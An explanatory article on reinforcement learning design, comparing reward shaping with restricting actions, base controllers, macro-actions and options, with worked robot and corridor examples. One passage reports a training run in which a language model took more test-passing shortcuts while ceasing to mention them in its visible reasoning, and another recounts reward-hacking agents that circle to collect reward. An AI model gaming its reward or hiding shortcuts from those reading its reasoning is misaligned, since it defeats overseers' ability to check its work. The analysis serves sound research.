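# Building solution knowledge into a learner through its actions, controllers and policy structure

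## Where can a designer put knowledge of how to solve a task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores how things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of that number over time. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. In principle the designer specifies only the score and the program works out the rest, but the designer usually knows something about how to do the task. For example, a walking robot should move its legs in turn, and a programmer should run the tests before declaring a bug fixed. Such beliefs about the means, as opposed to the goal, are solution knowledge. Learning from the score alone can be very slow, so designers have good reason to use this knowledge, which they can put into the score or into several other parts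 of the system.

### The learning problem

An example in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, contains most of the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A mobile robot with a rechargeable battery collects empty drink cans in an office. The learner, or agent, observes a state, here only whether the battery is high or low, and chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base and recharge. Everything outside the agent is the environment, which responds to each action with a new state and a reward, a single number. The reward is 1 for each can collected and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, so searching on a low battery can bring in cans but risks the −3.

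The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over time. For a task with no natural end that sum could grow without limit, and designers therefore discount it. They multiply each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the best achievable Q for every state and action could pick the action with the highest value in each state. Many algorithms estimate these values from experience, while others adjust the policy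 directly.

The designer has to make decisions even in this bare problem. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end and a reward of 1 at the lower exit. With γ = 0, only the next step counts, so only the last move into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell are worth the same, because the agent can still reach the goal later either way. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value, which is usually what people want. Murphy says that the choice of γ, like the design of the reward, has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

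Two other ways of producing behaviour need no reward. In behaviour cloning, the learner adjusts its policy until it makes the same choices that an expert made in recorded situations. A feedback controller computes a command from the gap between where a machine is and where it should be, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

### Sutton and Barto's advice

Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep solution knowledge out of the reward, which should specify what the agent is to achieve but not how. A chess program, for example, should earn reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Designers are most tempted to ignore this advice when reward is sparse, because the agent may wander for a long time without any sign of progress. They then add rewards for subgoals, and these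 shaped rewards can change which behaviour scores best.

According to a footnote to the advice, the initial policy and the initial value function are better places for this kind of knowledge. One version of the text adds "or in influences on these", which is broad enough to include almost any other part of the system.

The initial policy is what the agent does before it has learned anything. A designer might clone the behaviour of human drivers, for instance, and let trial and error start from there. For the initial value function, Sutton and Barto give a recipe later in the book. The designer writes down a guess v₀(s) at how good each state is, and the agent's estimate becomes

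v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

where x(s) is a list of numerical features that describe the state and w is a list of weights that the agent learns. If the weights start at zero, the agent begins with exactly the designer's guess, and learning then corrects it. Sutton and Barto attach two cautions. The guess does not always speed learning up, and the quality of the final estimate depends on the features, which are also the designer's choice.

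The advantage of putting knowledge in these places, rather than in the reward, is that training can correct the designer's mistakes. A bad starting guess slows learning, but the rewards still measure only the goal, so experience moves the estimates back towards the truth as far as the features allow. A bad reward keeps reinforcing the wrong behaviour however long the agent trains.

The contrast is less sharp than the footnote suggests. A designer can add rewards without changing the best policy by assigning every state a score, called a potential, and rewarding the agent for changes in that score, with the appropriate discounting. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them whose action values start at the potentials. For a broad class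 of policies, the two agents behave indistinguishably. Murphy notes that the equivalence holds in the tabular case, where the agent stores a separate number for each state and does not generalise between them. Within those limits, a designer can give the agent the same advice through either the reward or the initial value function.

### What counts as an action?

A driving exercise in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how much a designer decides before any learning starts. The driver's actions could be defined as movements of the accelerator, steering wheel and brake. They could also be defined further out, as torques on the tyres, or further in, as the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or as choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these levels, and leave the answer to the reader.

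Their general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and linkages therefore usually count as environment, even though they are inside its body. But the rule does not settle the exercise, because the designer decides what the agent can change. If the actions are destinations, something else has to steer and brake, and whoever built it had to know how. The agent gets that knowledge without having to learn it, but cannot improve on it. If the actions are muscle twitches, the agent has to discover how to steer, and it might find a better way than the designer had in mind.

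The level of the actions also affects how hard the task is to learn. An agent that sets the wheel and pedals ten times a second makes 12,000 decisions in a twenty-minute drive. If the only reward is 1 on arrival and γ is 0.99 per decision, the reward's discounted value at the start of the drive is less than 10⁻⁵², which is too small to guide learning. The designer can raise γ, but the agent still has to work out which of its decisions mattered. An agent that chooses destinations makes only one decision per drive, so it can tell which decision led to the result.

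The can-collecting robot already depends on a choice of this kind. "Search" is a single action for the agent, but other components carry it out by interpreting the sensors, navigating, and controlling the arm and gripper. The designer has also removed the option to recharge when the battery is high because, as Sutton and Barto remark, that would always be foolish. The omission does no harm here, since waiting also keeps the battery high and may bring in a can. In a more complicated task, it would be harder to be sure that removing an action was harmless.

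In recent robotics work, the boundary between what the designer supplies and what the learner learns is less obvious. *CANDO* (2026), a paper on learning corrections to robot policies, describes an earlier method that starts from a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement. The method freezes the network and lets the learner choose the noise. The learner's action is then a list of numbers with no physical meaning of its own, and the robot can make only the movements that the frozen network can produce.

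### Six places besides the reward

The table lists the main channels through which solution knowledge can enter without touching the definition of success.

| Channel | What the designer supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set of actions | The choices that exist | A glider can only nudge its wing angles up or down, or leave them alone |
| Time scale of actions | How long one choice lasts | A traveller picks a flight and does not plan each footstep to the gate |
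| Base controller | A controller that already does part of the job | A robot arm follows a planned path, and learning adds small corrections |
| Form of the policy | A formula or fixed part that the policy must contain | A car always brakes when its own learned forecast of a collision is high enough |
| Reference policy | A policy to stay close to | A chatbot pays a penalty for drifting from a model that copied human answers |
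| Tools of a software agent | The commands and information on offer | A coding agent has a command for running tests but none for publishing the code |

The glider example comes from a study by Reddy and colleagues that Sutton and Barto retell. The researchers wanted a simulated glider to gain height in turbulent rising air. In principle a pilot can set the wings to any angle, but after trying various possibilities the researchers settled on nine actions. Each action combined one of three changes to the angle of attack (up 2.5 degrees, down 2.5 degrees, or no change) with one of three changes to the bank angle (up 5 degrees, down 5 degrees, or no change). They also kept the bank angle within 15 degrees either way, which ruled out steep turns. The reward didn't need to include hints about how to soar for these restrictions to take effect.

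The time scale of an agent's actions is a separate choice from the number of actions available. Sutton and Barto point out that the same formalism can describe which muscles to twitch to grasp an object, which flight to take to a distant city, and which job to take to lead a satisfying life. Muscle twitches are too fine a level for planning a journey across a continent, but they may be the right level for hitting a baseball. A designer who gives the agent longer courses of action is guessing which stretches of behaviour belong together.

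With a base controller, the usual arrangement is a sum. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) defines it as the output of an existing controller plus the output of a learned policy, the residual, with the robot executing the total. *Residual MPC* (2025) gives a concrete version for robot joints, in which the learned correction shifts the target of a feedback controller:

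torque = K₁ × (commanded angle + λ × correction − actual angle) + K₂ × (commanded speed − actual speed) + commanded torque

K₁ and K₂ set how strongly the controller reacts to a gap in position or speed, and λ scales how far learning can move the target. If the correction is zero, the robot does what its original controller would have done. According to *Residual MPC*, an untrained correction should therefore have little effect, since random outputs could destabilise a controller that works.

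The braking car, one of Sutton and Barto's own suggestions, shows that a designer can fix part of a policy and leave the rest to learning. They compare it to the blink reflex, in which an animal learns to predict a poke in the eye but the link from the prediction to the blink is innate. Their other example is a vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger whenever it predicts that it might run out of power on the way. The designer can easily specify this response in advance and let the robot learn when it is needed, since that depends on the size of the house and the age of the battery, which the designer cannot know.

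These channels overlap. The joint formula above supplies a base controller and also changes the meaning of the agent's actions, which are now shifts in a target angle. The list is also incomplete. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted methods for building in prior information into seven patterns, and their scheme also covers knowledge about states and about how the environment responds. They found these methods scattered across many sub-fields, with little guidance on which method suits which problem.

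Rewards are better understood than actions in one respect, because a theorem identifies additions to the reward that a designer can later remove without changing the optimal policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, observe that actions have no such theorem. They studied offsets, quantities that a system adds to the agent's action during training and drops afterwards. An offset changes which states the agent visits, and nothing later cancels the change. In simulated control tasks, dropping the offset reduced performance by almost nothing when the policy's own output layer could reproduce it exactly and was free to keep learning. When the output layer could not reproduce it, dropping the offset lowered normalised return by between 0.44 and 0.78, a large part of the agent's performance. An offset on top of a frozen policy also remained necessary, and a correction added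 to a fixed base controller has the same arrangement. The agents learned these offsets without task knowledge from a designer, so the results bear on whether built-in help can be removed but leave open whether the help was right in the first place.

A designer who follows the textbook's advice leaves the reward alone and puts a belief about the task into the actions, the controller or the policy. The reward still measures only the goal, but the belief remains in the system, perhaps permanently, and may be wrong. Do these channels avoid the distorted incentives that shaped rewards create, or do they only move the designer's assumptions elsewhere?

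## How does limiting a learner's actions differ from rewarding the right ones?

A designer who wants a robot to look after its battery could give it extra reward for recharging, or remove the option to keep working when the battery is low. Both methods build in the designer's belief about how to do the job. The extra reward changes what the robot learns to maximise, whereas removing the option only limits its actions.

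### Scores and sets

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and let Π be the set of all policies the learner could adopt. Without help from the designer, the learner searches Π for the policy with the highest J.

An added reward term changes the quantity that the learner maximises. If B(π) is the expected discounted total of the extra rewards that policy π collects, the learner now looks for the highest value of

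J(π) + B(π)

Suppose that π₁ is better than π₂ under the true reward. The added term reverses their order whenever

B(π₂) − B(π₁) > J(π₁) − J(π₂)

In other words, the worse policy wins if it collects enough extra reward to make up for what it loses on the task. This is incentive distortion. The inequality also limits the damage. If π* is the best policy under the true reward and π′ is the best under the shaped reward, then

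J(π*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π*)

The designer can't lose more true return than the additional bonus that π′ collects compared with π*. This limit depends on the total bonus over all steps, so a small bonus can still allow a large loss if the learner can collect it at every step.

A restriction leaves J alone and replaces Π with a smaller set Π′. Any two permitted policies keep their order, so if π* is still in the set, it is still the best. If it is missing, the designer pays the restriction cost:

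C = (highest J in Π) − (highest J in Π′)

C is never negative, and tightening a restriction never lowers it. In exchange the designer hopes for easier learning. Learners rarely find the very best permitted policy in the time available, and what they achieve is

achieved return = (highest J in Π) − C − learning shortfall

where the shortfall is the gap between the best permitted policy and the one that the learner found. A restriction is worth having when it reduces the shortfall by more than C. More training tends to shrink the shortfall, but it does nothing to C, so a restriction that helps in a short training run can hurt in a long one.

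All of this assumes the learner trains on the true reward. If it trains on a proxy, a restriction doesn't change how the proxy ranks the remaining policies, so any mistakes in that ranking remain. Whether a smaller set of policies limits reward hacking is a separate question.

### A robot that would rather charge

The can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a small enough example to work through in full. The chapter gives the rules but not most of the numbers, so the figures here are illustrative. The robot collects an average of 2 cans per period when it searches and 1 when it waits. If it searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability 0.7 and otherwise drops to low. If it searches with a low battery, the battery stays low with probability 0.6 and otherwise dies. When the battery dies, the robot collects nothing in that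 period, receives a penalty of 3 for being rescued, and starts the next period with a high battery. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Its values satisfy

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(high) + 0.3 V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 V(high)

Putting the second equation into the first gives V(high) = 2 + 0.873 V(high), so V(high) = 2/0.127 = 15.75.

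Now suppose that the designer allows recharging at any time and pays a bonus b for it, in the belief that good robots keep their batteries charged. A robot that stays on the charger with a high battery collects b at every step:

b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b

A robot that works as before, and collects the bonus only when it needs to recharge, gets

(2 + 0.27b)/0.127

The first amount is larger whenever b is above 2. The table shows every behaviour open to a robot that starts with a high battery and follows a fixed rule, with and without a bonus of 3.

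| Behaviour | Value under the true reward | Value with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and recharge when low | 15.75 | 22.13 |
| Search, and wait when low | 12.70 | 12.70 |
| Search, and keep searching when low | 12.60 | 12.60 |
| Always wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Always recharge | 0.00 | 30.00 |

The bonus makes the most useless behaviour in the table rank first. A careful designer could prevent this by keeping b below 2, but that limit equals the average reward for searching, whatever the probabilities are, and isn't a fact about batteries. If people drink less during the summer holidays and a search brings in only 1.5 cans, a bonus of 1.8 that did no harm in spring will keep the robot on its charger.

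A restriction deletes rows from this table and leaves the true values of the other rows unchanged. Sutton and Barto leave out recharging on a high battery, which deletes the last row. That row has a true value of zero, so the restriction cost is zero. This restriction also makes the bonus harmless, because the robot can then recharge only after running its battery down, which it can do only by searching for cans. The best remaining behaviour is the one the designer wanted, however large b is.

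The protection depends on the designer having found every route to the bonus. Suppose the robot can also spin its wheels on the spot until the battery is low. It can then alternate between spinning and recharging, which is worth 4.74b from a high battery and beats doing its intended task once b exceeds about 6. The ban on recharging at high doesn't prevent this, because the robot recharges only when the battery is low.

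A mistaken ban causes a different kind of harm. Suppose the designer bars recharging when the battery is low, perhaps because the charger is far away and the trip looks like a waste of time. The first row of the table disappears. The best option on a low battery is now to wait there forever, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and so

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 V(high) + 0.3 × 10]

This gives a return of 4.7/0.37 = 12.70. The restriction therefore lowers the return by 3.05, or about 19% of the best return. For a robot that starts with a low battery, the loss is 4.17.

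The loss from banning recharging at low battery depends on facts the designer may not know. If the penalty for a rescue were less than about 0.87, a robot with a low battery would do best to keep searching and let somebody pick it up, so the ban would not reduce its return. The designer could not tell from the training record whether this was the case. A robot barred from recharging at low produces no data about recharging there, and its learning curve levels off at 12.70 just as it would if 12.70 were the best possible result. The designer can calculate that the loss is at most 7.30, since no policy can average more than 2 cans per step and a steady 2 per step is worth 20. To learn more, they would have to lift the ban and train again. The bonus produces a failure that is easier to notice, because the robot sits on its charger all day.

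### Rewards that paid for the wrong thing

The best-known real case of this kind of loop is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent learned first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv's article for a Danish physics magazine, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998), describes the balancing stage. At each step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only signal was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Averaged over 40 agents, an agent needed about 500 falls before it could keep its balance for 1,000 seconds. Randløv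 points out that the trainer did not need to know the right action in any situation, only which situations were good and which were bad.

Riding to a goal was harder, because an agent that has only just learned to balance is very unlikely to reach a distant target by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for getting closer. The agent learned to ride in circles and, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts, could go on collecting reward indefinitely without completing the task. Each circle earned a net reward, much like a step on the charger, because the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also cites a racing agent that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished its lap.

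Restricting the learner's actions would have been an awkward remedy here. Barring long turns would have stopped the circling, but a bicycle pointing the wrong way has to make a long turn to face its goal. The harmful and useful behaviours consist of the same actions in a different order.

Google found a less visible distortion in a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it to find out what a model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a training run in which the scoring process could see this reasoning, so training put pressure on the reasoning as well as the answers. Google looked at how often the model took shortcuts (reward hacking), such as writing code that passes a test without doing the job the test was meant to check.

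During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention grew from about 11 to about 46.

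In a simple model of that pressure, a shortcut adds h to the learner's reward and writing about it subtracts p. Without the pressure, the learner gains h whether or not it writes about the shortcut. With the pressure, it gains h − p if it writes about the shortcut and h if it doesn't. Silent cheating now earns more than open cheating, but it is no less attractive than before compared with honest work.

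This was a small run that did not feed into any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. That is fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the lack of mentions in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise, since the quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote about its shortcuts, not how many it took. The comparison run addressed the problem by making the reward depend on fewer things, which is close to what Sutton and Barto recommend.

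An extra reward term is not a distortion if it expresses something the designer wants. Sutton and Barto's chapter also describes a robot arm that earns 1 for each object it picks up and puts down, and suggests a small negative reward for jerky motion. If jerks wear out the joints, smoothness is part of what the designer wants, and the penalty belongs in the true reward. But if the designer only believes that smooth arms get more done, the penalty is solution knowledge, and the arm may handle fewer objects in order to move more smoothly. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the reward function alone whether it contains a distortion.

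The designer could also put a hard limit on the arm's acceleration. The arm would then never jerk, even when a sudden movement would save an object from falling.

### Is a ban just a very large penalty?

Shrinking the set of policies is mathematically an extreme case of changing their scores. If we keep the robot's full list of actions but set the reward for recharging on a high battery to minus infinity, every policy that might ever do this has a return of minus infinity, and every other policy keeps its original return. The learner will choose exactly as if the action did not exist. A ban therefore changes the ranking of policies only by moving all the forbidden ones to the bottom together.

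For a particular task, a finite penalty is usually enough. With a bonus of 3 for recharging, an extra penalty of 0.8 for recharging on a high battery would get the robot back to work. With a bonus of 100, the penalty would have to be more than 77. To set a penalty, a designer has to know roughly how much the learner could gain from the behaviour, whereas a ban only requires knowing that the behaviour is never worth having. Bans are therefore most useful when the designer is unsure of the rewards but sure that the behaviour is wrong for the task, as with a robot that should never drive down the stairs.

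The two methods also differ while the robot is still learning. A robot penalised for driving down the stairs has to fall, perhaps many times, before its value estimates reflect the penalty, whereas a robot without that action never falls. When a neural network estimates the values, a very large penalty can also distort the estimates for similar situations, because the network generalises between them. A reward of −1,000 at the top of the stairs can lower the estimates for the whole corridor, and the robot may then stop collecting cans there. Programmers usually ban an action by setting its probability to zero before the learner chooses, which doesn't distort the value estimates.

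A designer can penalize an outcome directly but often can't ban it. "Run out of battery" isn't on the robot's list of actions, so the designer can only remove the actions that lead to it, which requires knowing which ones those are. This is easy in the two-level example. Barring searches on a low battery ensures the robot never needs rescuing, without excluding the best policy, which never searches on a low battery. In a real office, a long corridor or a worn battery can leave the robot stranded on a trip that would otherwise be safe. The designer would have to bar many harmless trips to rule out every rescue, or penalize rescues and let the robot learn which trips to avoid.

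Designers also combine limits with rewards. The KL penalty used in training language models, for example, is a term in the reward that acts as a soft limit on how far the model moves from a reference model.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

If a restriction is a special kind of reward, then perhaps the problem is not that the designer used the reward, but how. Ng, Harada and Russell answered this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), using potentials. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

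F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot's designer sets Φ(high) = 5 and Φ(low) = 0. Recharging a low battery now earns an extra 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. A flat bonus of that size would be more than twice what is needed to keep the robot on its charger. But the potential also subtracts 5 whenever the battery drops from high to low, and 0.5 for every step on which it stays high. A robot that always recharges loses 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −5. A robot that works as the designer intended gains 4.5 at each recharge and loses 5 at each drop, and its value also falls by 5, from 15.75 to 10.75. Every behaviour in the table loses exactly 5, so their order stays the same.

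To see why, write out the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. B(π) is therefore the same for every policy and cannot reverse the order of any two. In tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise, a term that depends on where the agent finished also remains, and the agent may prefer one ending to another because of it.

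A potential-based reward would also have fixed the problem with the bicycle. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and we ignore discounting, riding 10 metres closer adds 10 to the reward and riding 10 metres away subtracts 10, so riding in a full circle adds nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any extra reward on transitions that does not have this form changes the best policy in some task. A designer who knows the task well may still be able to add a flat bonus without changing the best policy, as in the robot example when b is below 2, but guaranteeing this without knowing how the environment behaves requires a potential.

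That guarantee covers only the best policy, and says nothing about how soon the agent will find it. A bad potential slows learning just as a bad initial value does, and the algebra behind Wiewiora's equivalence result shows why. Q-learning, a common algorithm, moves its estimate Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and "max Q(s′, ·)" is the highest estimate for any action in the next state. Add the potential-based reward, and the error becomes

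r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

which is the same as

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the error of an agent that receives no extra reward but whose estimates are higher by Φ in every state. If the shaped agent's estimates start at zero and the other agent's start at Φ, the two agents make identical corrections.

Whether a design mistake is in the reward or elsewhere in the system doesn't reliably predict what will go wrong. With enough experience, a learner will correct for bad advice added to the reward through a potential function, but no amount of experience will let it correct a mistaken ban on an action, even though the ban leaves the reward unchanged.

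In practice, advice can have the same effect as a ban. Suppose the designer who distrusts recharging on a low battery gives that action a starting value of −100 instead of banning it. If the robot moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, and its other estimates are already accurate, it has to try recharging about 42 times before that looks better than waiting. A robot that experiments often will eventually try it that many times, but one that always picks the action with the highest estimate will never try it, just as if it were banned.

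### Delegation in economics

Economists have studied a similar choice between paying people for results and limiting what they may do. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Holmström considers an employer who cannot usefully tie pay to results and instead chooses which decisions an employee may make. The employee knows more about the situation but wants somewhat different things. In a standard version of the model, the right level of spending is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a manager always wants to spend b more than is right. For b up to one half, the employer's best rule is to let the manager spend anything up to 1 − b, so a more biased manager gets less freedom. Holmström and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), explain why paying for results can be the worse option. When a job has several parts and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards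 for the measurable parts draw effort away from the others, as when a teacher paid by test scores neglects whatever the tests leave out. They show that weak incentives combined with limits on what the employee may do can then work better. A reinforcement learner has no private preferences, so the comparison holds only where its reward differs from what the designer wants. The flat bonus for recharging creates such a difference, and barring the learner from the charger when its battery is high serves the same purpose as the spending cap.

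## Do hand-written macro-actions help, and what do they cost?

Besides removing actions, such as barring a robot from its charger, a designer can group several primitive actions into a single decision. The simplest such group is a macro-action, a fixed sequence such as "ten steps right". If the learner usually needs all ten steps, it makes far fewer decisions before it reaches a reward, but it overshoots whenever it needs only three.

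### Options and their values

A fixed sequence ignores everything that happens along the way. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined a more flexible package, the option, which has three parts:

- a set of states in which the learner may start it
- a policy that chooses the primitive actions while it runs
- a stopping rule β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s

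For example, a robot might have an option for docking with its charger. The option can start only where the charger is in sight, a hand-written controller steers the robot, and the option ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A primitive action is an option that always ends after one step. A fixed macro-action is an option whose actions and ending depend only on how many steps have passed.

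Suppose option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′. Its value, if the learner chooses as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, ·)]

where E is the average over everything that might happen. With k = 1 this is the ordinary equation for a primitive action. The power of k keeps the comparison between long and short options fair. With γ = 0.9, whatever follows a ten-step option counts for 0.35 of its value. A program that applied 0.9 once per decision would treat a ten-step walk as if it took no longer than a single step, and the learner would favour long options for no good reason. A slip in the discounting can therefore distort the learner's incentives even if nobody has touched the reward.

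### A corridor of 100 cells

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 99. With no knowledge of the corridor, it tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to move one cell left or right. A step into a wall leaves it where it is. Random steps mostly cancel out, so the time needed grows with the square of the distance. On average the robot takes 99 × 100 = 9,900 steps to reach cell 99.

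If ten-step macros replace the two actions, the far end is ten macros away. Reaching it takes 10 × 11 = 110 coin tosses, or about 1,100 steps. In general, macros of m steps divide the walking time by about m and the number of decisions by about m².

But the robot can now stop only on every tenth cell from 0 to 90 and, after bumping into the far wall, on every tenth cell from 99 down to 9. If it earns a reward only for stopping on cell 45, it will walk over that cell repeatedly without ever stopping there, however long it trains, and the restriction cost is the entire reward. The designer could make the macros end automatically at cell 45, but that would tell the robot what it was supposed to find out.

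The designer could instead keep the single steps and add the macros. The best policy is then still available, since four macros and five single steps reach cell 45 in 45 steps, the minimum. However, the learner has more choices to learn about.

| Choices on offer | Values to learn | Average steps to reach cell 99 by chance | Can it stop on cell 45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 200 | 9,900 | Yes |
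| Ten-step macros | 40 | about 1,100 | No |
| Both | 400 | about 1,200 | Yes |

Sutton and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated building of four rooms. They gave the learner two options in each room, each following a shortest path to one of the room's two doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with these options found the best route from every cell in two sweeps through the map, while planning with primitive actions had assigned values only to cells within two steps of the goal. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no option ended. A learner with both options and primitive actions still reached it much sooner in the first attempts than a learner with primitive actions alone. A learner with only the options also started quickly but ended up doing worse than the other two, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between doorways.

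Adding options can also slow learning. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard ways of giving a learner options helped only in limited circumstances, and they linked the effect to how the learner explores. The corridor shows how this can happen. If the reward is on cell 3, a robot that takes random single steps finds it after 12 steps on average. If the robot also has the macros and chooses among all four actions at random, then 20 times out of 21 a macro carries it away before it stops on cell 3. The best policy is still available, but the robot spends most of its time away from the reward.

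Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others showing that extra options can also slow planning when the learner's initial value estimates are too high. Each sweep sets a state's value to that of its best-looking choice, and adding options can raise that maximum but never lower it. The same effect helps when the initial estimates are too low.

### Letting the learner break off

A learner restricted to options loses some performance because it must finish each one it starts. It can instead compare, at each step, the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and switch if choosing again looks better. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the values are correct for the original policy, the new policy is never worse, and it is strictly better from any state that could lead to a worthwhile switch.

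The first test of interruption was a navigation task with seven landmarks and a controller that walked straight to each one. Going from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. A traveller who could stop heading for a landmark before reaching it cut corners and took 474 steps. Interruption therefore removed 126 of the 175 extra steps, with no further planning. In a second task, the learner had to move a weight from one position to another, and the supplied controllers brought it to a complete stop halfway. Interruption reduced the time from more than 200 steps to 121.

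The theorem is less useful in the corridor. The robot would decide when to interrupt a macro using values from uninterrupted macros, which never end on cell 45, so those values don't reflect the reward there. Interruption lets the learner make better use of what it already knows, but the learner still needs another way to discover a goal that its options skip.

### Programs with gaps

Designers may know the outline of a whole procedure, not just a few useful manoeuvres, and be unsure only about certain decisions. Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1998) describes how to write such an outline as a partial program. The program might make a robot follow a corridor until it meets an obstacle, then either back away or follow the wall around it. The designer leaves that choice open, and the learner makes it by trial and error.

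A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return among policies that obey the program. It is the best permitted policy, as discussed earlier, when the program is the restriction. The learner judges each open choice by its effect on the whole task.

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) divides a task into subtasks, each of which learns its own policy. In his best-known example, a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. Both jobs use the same navigation subtask. The value of choosing a subtask has two parts:

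value of the choice = reward expected during the subtask + reward expected afterwards, until the parent task is finished

The navigation subtask needs only the first part and can ignore whether a passenger is in the taxi, so the taxi learns only once how to drive to a place and uses that skill for both jobs. The resulting policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

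These two kinds of optimality can lead to different policies. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then reach its charger. The north door is 3 steps away and 12 steps from the charger. The south door is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the charger. A policy learned for the subtask "leave the room" uses the north door because it is closer, and the whole trip takes 15 steps. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the south door and takes 9 steps. If there were also a 7-step route through a storeroom that the program never enters, neither policy would use it.

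The subtask is reusable because it ignores what comes next, which is also why it takes the extra 6 steps. Dietterich lets the designer reduce the extra steps with a pseudo-reward, a bonus that exists only inside the subtask, such as extra points for leaving by the south door. This is a shaped reward on a smaller scale, so a bad bonus can teach the subtask to use the wrong door, just as one can keep a robot on its charger. The damage is easier to contain, though, because the parent task still counts only the real rewards and can stop choosing a subtask that performs badly if it has an alternative.

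### How long should a macro be?

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, measured the benefit of options by regret, which is the reward that the best policy would have collected over a period minus the reward that the learner did collect. They considered a learner that has options in place of its primitive actions, and split its regret after T steps into two parts:

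regret = cost of learning to use the options + T × (best average reward − best average reward with these options)

The second part is the reward lost per step because of the restriction, and it accumulates for as long as the system runs. The first part grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T. Suppose a learner with primitive actions has a regret of 200√T and a learner with options has a regret of 50√T + 0.05T. After a million steps, the options have halved the regret, from 200,000 to 100,000. After nine million steps the two learners are level, and from then on the learner with options has the higher regret, by a growing margin.

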